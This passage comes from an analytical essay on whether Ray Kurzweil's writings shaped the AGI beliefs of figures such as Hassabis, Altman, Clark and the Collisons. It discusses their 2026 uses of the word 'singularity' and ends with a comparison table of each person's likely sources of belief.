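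Hassabis had chosen the word "singularity" carefully. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth", and that he interpreted it as an era. At Stanford he explained that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year. He credited the idea to science-fiction writers. Kurzweil expects human-level AI at almost the same time, but he puts the singularity sixteen years after it.

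Hassabis said three things had changed by May: AI agents were starting to work, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) likewise links his forecast to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also wanted people outside the industry to hear the word because he thought they had little time to prepare. He had believed in AGI for about thirty years before he used the word in a keynote speech.

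Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, concluded from business data that the singularity had begun. Patrick Collison opened the company's conference at the end of April by declaring it day 119 of the singularity, as he recalled the next day in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. In an August letter to investors, Stripe (2026) repeated that the singularity had started on 1 January, but called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked and distanced itself from the "millenarian forecasts" that often go with it. The founders had seen long-run trends change sharply, such as the rate at which people start companies, and had decided to take the change seriously.

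Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled and that new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year. But these figures measure what customers did with AI tools, and someone could accept them and still doubt that a machine will ever do practically any cognitive task. The founders also described a bend in the trend, whereas Kurzweil expects a smooth curve. And Stripe had a commercial reason to call the moment historic, since the same letter announced its largest acquisition, of a company that connects software developers to AI models.

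Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for this all his life. Within days, Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, also disagreed, because he thought a singularity would require AI that set its own goals. Altman had argued that the change would be gradual and that daily life would go on much as before, so he and Jackson could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

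In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that this year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026) published the speech in *Import AI 477*. He took the term and its definition from Vinge's 1993 paper, but based his belief on recent events. He said that AI had contributed core insights to the solution of famous mathematical problems, that biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch, and that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

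Amodei, one of Kurzweil's readers, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", according to Axios. His phrase may even suit Kurzweil's theory better, since the theory is based on exponential growth. Legg told an interviewer around 2008 that he didn't know about a "singularity". The two researchers whose debts to Kurzweil are best documented have therefore been reluctant to use the word, while Musk, Altman, the Collisons, Clark and Hassabis all use it and are not known to owe their belief to him. These are too few people to establish a general rule, but among them, use of the word "singularity" is a misleading way to identify Kurzweil's readers.

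Kurzweil did a lot to make the word "singularity" famous, and its fame has made it poorer evidence of his influence on any one person. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that he was the main source of a given person's belief in AGI. Suppose also that in 2005, outside the old mailing lists, half of the people he had convinced used the word, compared with only 5% of other believers. Hearing someone use it would have multiplied the odds by ten, raising the probability from 30% to about 81%. If 40% of other believers used it by 2026, and still half of those he had convinced, hearing it would multiply the odds by only 1.25, raising the probability to about 35%.

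### Belief before and after working systems

People's actions before AI worked well are better evidence of where their belief came from than the terms they used afterwards. In 2010 few results could have persuaded Hassabis, so his belief must have come from somewhere else, such as his reading, friends or temperament. By 2026 an executive could come to believe in AGI by watching an agent write software, without having heard of Kurzweil.

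Clark falls somewhere in between. He was a Bloomberg reporter when he decided to join OpenAI in 2016, and on 2 August that year he explained in a message that "AI is more important than anything else". A Bloomberg podcast host read it out a decade later, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. The message is excellent evidence because Clark wrote it at the time and changed his career. If by "AI" he meant something like AGI, it shows that he held the third and fourth beliefs, that AGI matters most and is worth a career. But DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March, so he already had striking results to go on. His quotation from Vinge in 2026 doesn't show what persuaded him ten years earlier.

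Kurzweil could still have influenced people who committed themselves only after seeing results, as he may have influenced Amodei. But the later someone changed their mind, the less his books are needed to explain the change. Hinton and Hofstadter were convinced in 2023, when hundreds of millions of people could try a chatbot.

### The people compared

The table covers the people whose beliefs matter most to the argument, roughly in order of how strongly the evidence points to Kurzweil. A dash means there is no good evidence either way.

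| Person | Exposure to Kurzweil | Earlier interest in AI | Contact with AI-risk organizations | Strongest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Read the 1999 book by about 2001 | Thesis on prediction, 1996; job at Webmind | Prize in 2008; Summit in 2010 | Contributing source, mainly of the date |
| Bill Joy | Met him in 1998; read the 1999 book early | Thought thinking machines far off | None existed yet | Contributing source of the date; little action |
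| Dario Amodei | Read the 2005 book | – | Discussion with MIRI, 2013 | Probable contributing source of his interest |
| David Dalrymple | Mentor from the age of eight | – | Later worked on AI safety | Probable contributing source of his interest |
| Peter Diamandis | Read the 2005 book | Mainly interested in space | His school bought the Summit | Changed his career, but not clearly because of AGI |
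| Keith Kleiner | Read the 2005 book | Early Google employee | – | Contributing source of a belief in faster computing |
| Yonatan Adiri | Received the 2005 book from Shimon Peres | – | – | Contributing source of a belief in fast change |
| Larry Page | Knew him by 2009; hired him in 2012 | Wanted to build AI by 2000 | – | Possible source of the date only |
| Demis Hassabis | Possibly through Legg | Since his teens | Summit in 2010; met Thiel through Yudkowsky | Not necessary; possible indirect source of the date |
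| Peter Thiel | Shared the Summit stage | – | Major donor to the institute | Possible source, but not of his giving |
| Tasha McCauley | Attended his school | – | – | Influence not shown |
| Marc Andreessen | Named him a "patron saint" | – | Hostile to talk of existential risk | Borrowed an idea; belief in AGI unclear |
| Bill Gates | Praised his forecasts | – | – | Influence not shown |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Endorsed the 2024 book | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010 | – | Influence not shown |
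| Sam Altman | Similar phrases in essays | – | MIRI's head read drafts; credits Yudkowsky | AI-risk writers are the better-documented source |
| Elon Musk | Knew of him through Page | – | Read Bostrom; funded Tegmark's institute | Hassabis and Bostrom are better-documented sources |
| Jaan Tallinn | – | – | Major donor | Influence not shown |
| Luke Nosek | – | – | Firm funded by the institute's patron | Hassabis kept him convinced |
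| Jack Clark | – | Joined OpenAI in 2016 | – | Took his definition from Vinge; source of belief unknown |
| Patrick and John Collison | – | – | – | Belief followed business data |
| Ilya Sutskever | Colleague at Google | Studied neural networks under Hinton | – | Influence not shown |
| Sergey Brin | Spoke at his school | Wanted to build a safe HAL | – | Influence not shown |
| Ben Goertzel | Spoke at the same Summits | Science fiction; Webmind from 1997 | The institute's director of research | Not necessary |
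| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Debated his ideas for years | Read Vinge as a teenager | Founded the institute | Not necessary |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Knew Legg's forecast | Long careers in neural networks | – | Working systems changed their minds |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Shared panels in 2000 and 2006 | Wrote about minds and machines | Spoke at the first Summit | Not sufficient |
| Scott Aaronson | Read the 2005 book | Computer scientist | – | Not sufficient |
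| Mitch Kapor | Bet against him in 2002 | – | – | Not sufficient |
| Paul Allen | Cited one of his essays | Funded brain research | – | Not sufficient |
| Gary Marcus | Exchanged emails about 2029 | Psychologist and AI critic | – | Not sufficient |
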